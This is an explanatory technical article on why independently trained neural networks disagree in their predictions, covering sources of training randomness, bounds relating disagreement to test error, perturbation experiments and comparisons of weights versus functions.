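# Prediction disagreement between independently trained neural networks

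## What does it mean for two networks trained the same way to disagree?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Training is partly random. If an engineer trains the same network twice, with the same procedure and data but different random elements, the two resulting models usually score almost equally well on new examples but give different answers on many of them. Researchers call this prediction disagreement. It matters when someone acts on a single answer or when a company replaces a working model with a retrained copy.

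In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained one image classifier, a 50-layer network called ResNet-v2-50, five separate times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Each of the five networks classified about 76% of the test images correctly, but two of these networks gave different labels on about 15% of the images. That disagreement rate can't be inferred from their nearly identical accuracies. Even when all five networks chose the right category, their confidence in it could differ widely.

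### Runs, seeds and where the chance comes in

A run is one complete training of a network. Most of the randomness in a run comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) explains that two runs would produce identical networks if they began from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, and nothing else varied.

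Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examine the sources of randomness in training one at a time. The program draws the starting weights at random, typically from a bell curve centered on zero. It then shuffles the training examples and feeds them to the network in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch, so a different order leads to different adjustments. Many training procedures also use data augmentation, which alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a picture. Some use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. An experimenter can give each of these sources its own seed, then change one seed and keep the others fixed.

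The random seed controls different things in different training recipes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of adapting an existing language model to new data, the seed sets only the order of the data and the starting values in one part of a small set of extra weights that the adaptation adds. Most of the model starts out the same in every run.

Hardware is the one source of difference that no seed controls. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation. As *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a fully auditable training run, explains, this rounding makes the result of a sum depend on how the machine groups it. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers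 first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most training, may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that chip. Two different models of GPU can therefore produce different networks from the same seed, even if each repeats its own result exactly.

On a single machine, the grouping can also vary between executions, because common GPU software gives up a fixed order for speed. Summers and Dinneen measured an output difference of 0.003% from this cause in one operation, and a slowdown of roughly 15% when they forced the software to behave identically each time. Even differences this small matter, because training can amplify a change in the last digit of a single weight into a visibly different network. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues considered this source of variation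 very hard to avoid, at least on GPUs and in large distributed systems. Some developers have since removed it. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software of the large language model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Such software lets a developer repeat a run exactly, but it doesn't make networks trained with different seeds agree.

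### Counting the disagreements

Write $h$ and $h'$ for the networks that two runs produce, $X$ for an input and $Y$ for its correct label. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, define the two quantities that the whole subject turns on:

$$\text{test error}(h) = \Pr[h(X) \neq Y], \qquad \text{disagreement rate}(h,h') = \Pr[h(X) \neq h'(X)].$$

In practice, one measures test error and disagreement on a finite set of held-out examples, which neither network saw in training. Test error is the share of these examples that a network labels wrongly, and the disagreement rate is the share on which the two networks predict different labels. Only test error depends on the correct label $Y$, so disagreement can be measured on unlabelled inputs.

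The second quantity has several names. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists "churn", "jitter" and "Hamming prediction differences". "Churn" is most useful as a name for the disagreement rate between a model and its retrained or updated successor, though Bhojanapalli and colleagues use it for any two runs.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two classifiers disagree. If two classifiers sort the same 1,000 images into cats and dogs, and each misclassifies exactly 100, both have a test error of 10%. With only two classes, they must give the same wrong answer whenever both misclassify an image, so they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore depends on how many images both misclassify.

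| Missed by both | Missed by the first only | Missed by the second only | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Suppose two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If $k$ images are missed by both networks, and both give the same wrong label on each, the networks disagree on $200 - 2k$ images. Their disagreement rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20% while both accuracies stay at 90%.

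The upper limit holds generally. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate of two classifiers never exceeds the sum of their test errors, and the proof takes a line or two: when two networks give different labels to one image, at most one of the labels is correct, so every disagreement uses up at least one error. There is also a floor when the accuracies differ. A classifier that misses 130 images must disagree with one that misses 100 on at least 30 of them, because the second cannot share all of the first one's mistakes. For test errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, then,

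$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{disagreement rate} \;\le\; \min(e_1 + e_2,\, 1).$$

For two ImageNet networks that are each wrong on 24% of the images, this permits any rate from 0 to 48%.

With more than two classes, networks can also disagree on an image they both miss, as when one labels a cat a fox and the other labels it a rabbit. If both miss the same $k$ images and give different wrong labels on $m$ of those, the number of disagreements becomes $200 - 2k + m$. The maximum is still 200, but two networks that miss exactly the same 100 images may now disagree on anywhere from none to all of them.

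These limits apply to any two classifiers, however someone came by them. Two runs of one recipe are a more special pair, because they are independent draws from the same source, and that tightens the upper limit on average. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, worked this out in 2004 for the two-class case. Let $e_x$ be the probability that a fresh run mislabels input $x$. Two independent runs disagree on $x$ if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, which has probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Averaging over inputs, with $e$ for the average test error and $d$ for the expected disagreement rate, gives

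$$d = 2\left(e - \mathbb{E}[e_x^2]\right) \le 2(e - e^2),$$

where the last step holds because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. At a test error of 10% the ceiling is 18%, slightly below the 20% that one hand-picked pair could reach. The reason is easy to see with the 1,000 images. Ten runs with entirely separate misses would use up every image, so an eleventh would have to repeat someone's mistakes. (With many classes the same reasoning gives $2e - e^2$, or 19%.) Madani and colleagues had in mind runs on different training sets, but the algebra needs only independent draws, and it carries over to runs that differ in nothing but the seed.

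The formula also shows that disagreement depends on how a recipe spreads its errors over the inputs. Suppose every run misses the same 100 images and no others. Then $e_x$ is 1 for those images and 0 elsewhere, and the runs never disagree. Suppose instead that each run has a 50% chance of missing each of 200 images and always gets the other 800 right. The test error is again 10%, but the expected disagreement rate is now 10% as well. Real image classifiers also tend to have a disagreement rate close to their test error, though the bounds don't require it.

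The inequality also gives a minimum for the error, based on the observed disagreement. In the two-class case, an expected disagreement rate of 18% implies an average test error of at least 10%. It gives no useful maximum. Madani and colleagues give the example of a learner that always outputs the same answer, so its runs agree perfectly but may be wrong about half the time.

Both rates also depend on where the inputs come from, so a disagreement rate measured on photographs may not hold for sketches. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues study distribution shift with PACS, a dataset that contains the same seven classes of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They train networks on one style and test them on the others.

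### A changed label and a changed probability

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and its label is the class with the highest probability. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore flip the label. If one run gives an image 50.1% cat and 49.9% dog, and another gives 49.9% cat and 50.1% dog, the two disagree even though their outputs are almost the same. If one run gives 99% cat and another 60% cat, their outputs are far apart, but this doesn't count as a disagreement because both predict cat.

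Bhojanapalli and colleagues make the first point precise using a network's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities on an input. Two networks can give different labels only if the total difference between their probabilities, summed over all classes, exceeds the smaller of their two margins. In the near-tie above, the margins are 0.002 and the total difference is 0.004, so the labels can differ. If both networks have a margin of 0.9 on an image, the total difference must be very large for their labels to differ.

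Disagreement between runs might therefore be mostly near-ties tipping one way or the other. To test this, the same researchers devised a softer measure. They divide each network's probabilities by its largest one, so that the top class always gets 1, and then take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks. The near-tie scores about 0.004 on this measure, compared with 1 under the disagreement rate, and the pair at 99% and 60% scores about 0.33, compared with 0. The soft measure was also substantial on the image collections they tried, so although near-ties account for some of the flips, the runs do assign different probabilities.

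A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence, for example, it is right on about 80%. A network can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance if it is right nine times in ten but always assigns 99% confidence. An ensemble is a group of models that produce one joint answer. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different seeds, then uses the average to choose the label.

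### Comparing predictions and comparing weights

Besides comparing what two networks predict, one can compare their weights, and a good deal of research does so using terms borrowed from the description of landscapes.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples, so a confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss and a confident right answer adds almost nothing. Weight space is the set of all possible settings of the weights. Each setting is a point in this space, which has one dimension per weight, and the loss can be pictured as the height of the ground at that point. A run is a path that starts at a random point and gradually moves downhill.

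Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use two further terms. A basin is a region of weight space where the loss stays low along straight lines between its points. A loss barrier is the hump, if there is one, on the straight line between two trained networks. With weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and loss $\ell$, its height is

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

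The first term is the loss of a blend of the two networks, and the other two terms subtract the loss one would expect the blend to have, based on the losses of the two networks. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. If the barrier is roughly zero, researchers conventionally consider the two networks to be in the same basin.

Two networks in different basins may still have learned the same thing, because different weights can express exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this can happen. The simplest involves the small units that make up a network's hidden layers, each of which has incoming and outgoing weights. If two units in a layer are swapped along with all their connections, the next layer still receives the same numbers through the same weights. The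 network is now at a different point in weight space, but its output is the same for every possible input. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. With some common kinds of unit, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

Because the starting weights are random, two runs need not arrange their units in the same way. Their weights may look unrelated even when their predictions match, so a large distance or a high loss barrier between their weights is weak evidence of disagreement unless one first matches the units of one network to those of the other.

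Comparing predictions avoids this problem, but one can only compare them on the inputs one has. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the inputs a network receives often occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Two settings of the weights can then agree closely on everything in the data and differ substantially elsewhere. A disagreement rate of zero on a test set would show that two runs behave alike on inputs of that kind, but not whether they do so on other inputs.

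## How much do separate runs disagree, and what causes it?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a middling rate of disagreement on ImageNet. They also measured it on several other image collections, using ten runs for each and varying the starting weights, data order and augmentation. CIFAR-10, which most later experiments use, has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has as many images but 100 classes. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals sorted by species.

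| Images | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Rate where one network is right | Rate where that network is wrong | Soft measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% | 71.3% |

Less accurate networks don't always disagree more. The CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist networks disagree equally often, although their accuracies differ by 12 points. The ImageNet networks are only slightly more accurate than the CIFAR-100 networks but disagree just over half as often.

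The fourth and fifth columns split the test images by whether one network of the pair labels them correctly. The two networks disagree much more often on images that this network gets wrong than on those it gets right. On CIFAR-10, the first network labels about 9,397 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the second gives a different, and therefore wrong, label to about 246 of them. The first network mislabels about 603 images, and the second disagrees with it on about 325 of those. Since the two are equally accurate on average, the second must be right on about 246 of the 325. On the other 80 or so, both networks are wrong but give different labels. They give the same wrong label to the remaining 280 or so of the 603.

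The two runs therefore share about 360 errors. If each network's errors were spread randomly over the test images, they would share only about 36, so some images are hard for every run. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are many more possible wrong labels for each image, and in about 40% of the disagreements between two networks, both are wrong.

The soft measure, in the last column, is higher than the disagreement rate in every row, whereas it would be close to zero if the runs differed only in near-ties. Some of the excess on ImageNet and iNaturalist comes from adding up small differences over a thousand or more classes. But the probabilities also differ far more than near-ties would allow on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

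### Removing the sources of randomness one at a time

To find what causes the disagreement, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. They fixed the starting weights by reusing the seed. To fix the data order, they generated the shuffled and augmented batches once and fed the same stored sequence to every run. They did this first on a CPU, where the arithmetic repeats exactly.

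| What the runs had in common | Disagreement rate on a CPU |
|---|---|
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 7.96% |
| Starting weights only | 5.74% |
| Data order only | 7.87% |
| Both | 0% |

Fixing the data order alone achieves almost nothing, while fixing the starting weights alone removes a little over a quarter of the disagreement.

In the middle rows, runs that differ only in data order and augmentation disagree on 5.74% of the images, and runs that differ only in starting weights disagree on 7.87%. Each figure is more than half of the total disagreement, so the total can't be the sum of the two.

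On a GPU, the figures were similar when the runs shared only the starting weights (5.85%) or only the data order (7.73%). When the runs shared both, they still disagreed on 3.7% of the images. The only remaining difference was GPU rounding, which varies between executions and made the weights diverge within 100 training steps. When the researchers trained models on CPUs under the same conditions, the weights were identical after 10,000 steps.

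### Changing a single bit

Summers and Dinneen ran a larger experiment of this kind and got a more extreme result, in which each source of randomness alone caused about as much disagreement as all of them together. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and reached about 90% accuracy. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. Networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. The rate was 10.6% for data order, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for GPU rounding alone. When all the sources varied at once, it was 10.7%.

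Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and changing the last bit moves the weight to the next number the machine can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They picked one weight in the first layer at random, changed it by one bit before training, and kept everything else identical. In one such pair, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but the two networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. Final predictions still differed between runs, with an average disagreement rate of 10.6% across 100 runs with different one-bit changes.

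The result held for most of the other networks they tried, including a small language model that predicts the next word of a text.

| Data and network | Everything varies | One bit varies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer ResNet | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Penn Treebank, small language model | 17.4% | 17.7% |
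| MNIST, small image network | 0.56% | 0.30% |

The exception is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that the network classified with 99.1% accuracy. On MNIST, changing one bit produced only about half as much disagreement as a full change of seed.

Such a tiny difference can grow because every training step acts on the result of the last. In its simplest form, a step moves each weight against the slope of the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, $\eta$. Suppose two copies of a network differ by a small amount $\delta$ in some direction, and the loss has curvature $\lambda$ in that direction. After one step on the same data they differ by about

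$$(1 - \eta\lambda)\,\delta.$$

The copies move closer together where the loss curves gently upward, because the factor lies between 0 and 1. They move apart where the loss curves downward, because $\lambda$ is negative and the factor exceeds 1. They also move apart where the loss curves upward so steeply that $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, because each step then overshoots. If the difference grew by 10% per step, an initial gap of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would reach 1 after about 225 steps, far fewer than the about 49,000 steps for which Summers and Dinneen trained their networks.

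A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, is a good comparison because its loss is convex. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a model, none of its test predictions changed. When they added a single hidden layer, the instability returned.

Later theoretical work describes how sensitive training can be to its starting point. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a three-layer network on two of the CIFAR-10 classes and mapped which starting points led to which outcomes. At large learning rates the map was fractal, so very close starting points could lead to different outcomes. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) analyzes a two-layer model with eight training examples and shows that training can meet the conditions for "riddling", in which every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily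 close to it that lead elsewhere. Results from models this small can show that the training rule permits such behavior, but not how often it occurs in large networks.

A small change also needs a long enough training run to cause almost as much disagreement as a different seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a slightly larger change, multiplying one random weight by 1.001. In short runs, two networks that differed only in this weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of the test images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the rates were almost equal, at 5.14% and 5.19%.

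Jordan found the same pattern in the spread of accuracies. In runs of four epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points, and varying data order and augmentation as well gave 0.45. At 64 epochs, with 4,000 runs per condition, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160.

GPU rounding alone caused 3.7% disagreement in one experiment, less than half the full rate, but caused the full rate in the other. Training length may explain the difference, but this is only a guess because the two recipes also differed in other ways.

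### When in training a small change matters

Kwok and colleagues wanted to know at what point a network stops being so sensitive. They used a procedure that they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step, which can be step zero.
2. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of the copy.
3. Train both to the end on the same batches in the same order, with the same augmentation and exactly repeatable arithmetic.
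4. Compare the two finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two networks come out identical, so any difference at the end must come from step 2.

Their main experiments used a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They varied the perturbation's size from 0.01% to 10% of the size of the initial weights. Some perturbations pointed in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch, and others in a random direction. To make even smaller changes, they perturbed only a fraction of the weights, down to a single one.

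They compared the finished networks mainly by the loss barrier, computed from 11 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of weights. They also measured the distance between the weights, the barrier after matching up the two networks' units, and the similarity of the last hidden layers' outputs. They did not count changed labels, so their results concern whether two runs end in the same basin. Two networks in one basin can still disagree on individual inputs.

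At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight, a perturbation far smaller than ordinary hardware noise, also did so. Matching up the units didn't lower these barriers, so the perturbations had probably done more than rearrange the same network. When the researchers applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only the largest perturbations, at 10%, still produced a barrier.

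Kwok and colleagues attribute the instability in the first steps mainly to the state of an untrained network, because even perturbations in random directions produced high barriers early on. Most training recipes begin with a warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate from a low value. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the networks more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers, but even both changes together didn't remove the barriers at the start.

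According to the formula above, a slower warm-up should improve stability, since a smaller $\eta$ brings the growth factor closer to 1. But a constant factor above 1 would make the distance between the networks grow exponentially, and the measured distance didn't, so the full mechanism is still unclear. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) on stability are also unclear, because the study's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

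A network that is little affected by one small change can still diverge under thousands of them. This could explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the idea of a brief sensitive phase. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary, yet the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as if it had varied from the beginning. They left the randomness on for the remaining 450 epochs, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything fixed. Kwok and colleagues also confirmed that continuing noise produces higher barriers than a single perturbation. Jordan made single changes at different times too but, unlike Kwok and colleagues, counted changed labels, and found that the finished networks disagreed more when the change came earlier.

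In language models, sensitivity can also appear later and in bursts. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A perturbation of size $10^{-5}$ to the checkpoint from step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but left accuracy at 56.0%. PIQA questions have two options, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers. After 1,000 more training steps, the perturbed and unperturbed models differed in 27% of their top predictions if they started from the sensitive checkpoint, and in 1–1.5% if they started from an insensitive one. The loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the sensitive period.

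### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Developers often train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then train it further on a specific task (fine-tuning), so the second stage doesn't start from random weights. Kwok and colleagues repeated their procedure during fine-tuning and found that pretrained networks were much more stable overall, though not uniformly.

The clearest case was a 50-layer image network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When pretraining was nearly complete, perturbations of up to 1% left no measurable barrier between the two copies. Their weights still ended about 40 units apart, whether the perturbation was 1% or a thousand times smaller, so the copies had moved well away from each other within a single basin. Fine-tuning in the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, was slightly less stable, and stopping pretraining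 early made both directions less stable.

For language models, more pretraining sometimes had the opposite effect. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, both of which involved judging how two pieces of text relate, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, it also became less stable with longer pretraining. The researchers suggest that a model can fit its pretraining text so closely that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this explanation.

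### Do the starting weights or the data order matter more?

Studies disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that the starting weights had the larger effect on disagreement. Data order mattered more at higher learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. In the ablation by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the starting weights also had the larger effect, while Summers and Dinneen found no difference.

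*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much different sources of randomness change test scores on five tasks, including image classification, text classification and predicting how molecules bind. For each source, the researchers trained with 200 seeds and kept the other sources fixed. Jordan cites the paper as evidence that data order has a larger effect than initialization, but the paper describes the two as "on par". Drawing a new sample of training data had a larger effect than either. Two runs with the same test score can disagree on many inputs, so this ranking may not apply to disagreement.

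The sensitivity of training explains much of this conflict. If any small difference eventually grows to about the same size, then each source can produce nearly all the disagreement by itself, and adding a second source changes little. One source matters more than another only when this growth is incomplete. Networks with different starting weights are far apart from the first step, whereas networks with the same starting weights but different data orders start together and separate during training. A low learning rate or a short run should therefore make the starting weights look more important. This fits what Fort and colleagues saw when they changed the learning rate and what Jordan saw when he changed the length of training.

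Recent work on language models mostly finds that starting weights and data order cause similar amounts of variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights and found that the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to rank the conditions. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tracks how much different kinds of text contribute to training, data order may cause somewhat more variation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two affect accuracy on unfamiliar inputs equally.

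Image generators are a partial exception. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures the variation between runs in a standard score for the realism of generated images. These models also learn from images with random noise mixed in, which adds a third source of randomness. Varying only this noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the starting weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. No single source reproduced the full variation, but their effects overlap, since independent contributions of this size would add up to more than the observed total. Most of the runs that differed only in data order had nearly identical scores, and a few bad runs caused most of the spread. The researchers also retrained one model 24 times with every seed fixed, and ruled out hardware rounding as the source of the variation.

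## Do separate runs learn different functions, or the same function in different weights?

Two networks that label the same image differently have learned different functions, but the disagreement rates above don't show how different those functions are. Separate runs might all find roughly the same solution, with some random variation, or each might find its own. In 2019, Fort and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing networks from separate runs with networks from a single run. They use the word "mode" for a distinct function, regardless of which weights express it.

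They trained a small convolutional network, a medium-sized one and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, reaching test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% respectively. For harder tasks, they trained the same ResNet architecture on CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Many of their detailed comparisons use the two weaker networks, whose high test errors allow a lot of disagreement.

### One run compared with several

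Fort and colleagues compared weights by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two networks' weights when each set is treated as one long arrow from the origin:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Predictions were compared using the disagreement rate.

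Checkpoints from late in a single run had similar weights and mostly gave the same labels. Networks from different runs had nearly orthogonal weights and disagreed much more, by about the same amount for every pair of runs. In a map of the predictions made with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, each run's checkpoints formed a separate cluster, far from the others.

The case for separate modes has to depend on the predictions, because the near-orthogonal weights are weaker evidence. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, so runs that start at random points will look orthogonal unless training makes their weights more similar. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) adapted a model to predict brain scans by training a small set of added weights from 15 different seeds.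 The weight updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.026, yet the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The updates were nearly orthogonal because each included a randomly drawn part that training hardly altered.

### Sampling around one solution

There are cheaper ways to get several networks than training each from scratch. One can take a single trained network and vary its weights, and several popular methods for estimating a network's uncertainty do this. If the variants differed from each other as much as separate runs do, separate runs would not be finding anything that isn't already available near one solution. Fort and colleagues tried four methods:

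- **Random directions:** pick a random direction in weight space, move the finished network various distances along it, and repeat with other directions.
- **Dropout:** switch off random parts of the finished network.
- **Diagonal Gaussian:** record the average and spread of each weight over the last steps of training, then draw every weight independently from a bell curve with that average and spread.
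- **Low-rank Gaussian:** find the few directions in which the weights varied most over those steps, and draw random combinations of movements along them.

Some of the resulting networks were far from the original in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. On the t-SNE map, none of the samples reached another run's cluster.

The researchers also tested a sampler designed to move from one solution to another within a single run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an 18-layer ResNet and three cycles of 50 epochs, it produced networks that differed considerably, but less than networks from separate runs did.

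### The diversity–accuracy plane

Damaging a network can always raise its disagreement rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a sampling method is useful. A network that guesses at random disagrees with almost everything. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network by its accuracy $a$ and its normalized disagreement, which is its disagreement rate with a reference network divided by its test error $1-a$. They call this the diversity–accuracy plane. A useful sampling method produces points with high disagreement and little loss of accuracy.

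To show what is possible, they drew two idealized curves on the plane. The upper one assumes that the two networks' errors are unrelated. Let the reference network have accuracy $a^*$, and let there be $C$ classes. The two networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability $a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)a$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a^*)(1-a)$. If each then picks one of the $C-1$ wrong labels at random, they pick different ones with probability $(C-2)/(C-1)$. The expected disagreement rate is therefore

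$$d_{\text{upper}} = a^*(1-a) + (1-a^*)\,a + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

For two networks with 90% accuracy and ten classes, this is $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{9}$, or about 18.9%. On 1,000 images, each network would be wrong alone on 90, and they would give different wrong labels to about nine more. Dividing by the test error of 10% puts the pair at 1.89 on the vertical axis. A hand-picked pair could disagree on 20% of images, so the curve isn't an absolute maximum.

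The lower curve describes a network that is only a noisy copy of the reference. Suppose each of the reference network's labels changes, with probability $p$, to one of the other labels at random. A right label that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong one becomes right with probability $1/(C-1)$, so the copy's accuracy is

$$a = a^*(1-p) + (1-a^*)\,\frac{p}{C-1}.$$

Since $p$ is also the disagreement rate, solving for it gives the lower curve:

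$$d_{\text{lower}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{C a^* - 1}.$$

With ten classes and a reference accuracy of 90%, a noisy copy with 85% accuracy would disagree with the reference on about 5.6% of inputs. A network with the same 85% accuracy but errors unrelated to those of the reference would disagree on about 23.3%. The lower curve, which shows the noisy copy, is at zero when the accuracies are equal because any change to the labels lowers accuracy in this model.

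The four sampling methods produced points between the two curves, trading accuracy for disagreement. On CIFAR-100, the simple noise model fitted well once the researchers gave wrong labels a higher probability of changing than right ones. In the best fit, the probability that a wrong label changed was the probability that a right label changed, raised to the power 0.22. If 5% of the right labels changed, about half of the wrong ones did.

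Separate runs were higher on the plane than any of the four methods at similar accuracy. The gap grew with harder datasets and stronger networks, so the result probably doesn't depend on the weak networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments. But separate runs stayed well below the upper curve. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured disagreement on 5.7% of images for their CIFAR-10 networks and 15.2% for their ImageNet networks. If the networks' errors were unrelated, those rates would be about 12% and 42%. Separate runs therefore learn different functions that share many errors.

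### Predictions on unfamiliar images

Fort and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is a digit, so no answer is correct and the training data give little guidance on which label to choose. The researchers took five networks from each method and compared their full probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If network $m$ assigns probability $p_m(c)$ to class $c$, and $\bar p(c)$ is the average over the $M$ networks, their version of it is

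$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c} p_m(c)\,\log\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)},$$

averaged over the images. It is zero when all the networks assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart.

| Source of the networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

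Separate runs differed from each other about two and a half times as much as checkpoints of one run, and 11 times as much as samples from the diagonal Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, separate runs again differed most, by a wider margin than on undamaged images.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

The straight line between two trained networks typically crosses a region of high loss, but research from 2018 showed that there is usually a curved path between them on which the loss stays low. The usual picture of a loss landscape, in which each run ends in its own valley with high ground in between, is therefore incomplete. Fort and colleagues built a low-loss path by taking points along the straight line, training from each until it reached a nearby point with low loss, and joining the results.

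The predictions changed along the path, even though accuracy stayed roughly constant. If each small step corrects one error and introduces another, the network can end up misclassifying a very different set of images at the same accuracy. A low-loss path therefore doesn't show that the networks at its ends learned the same function.

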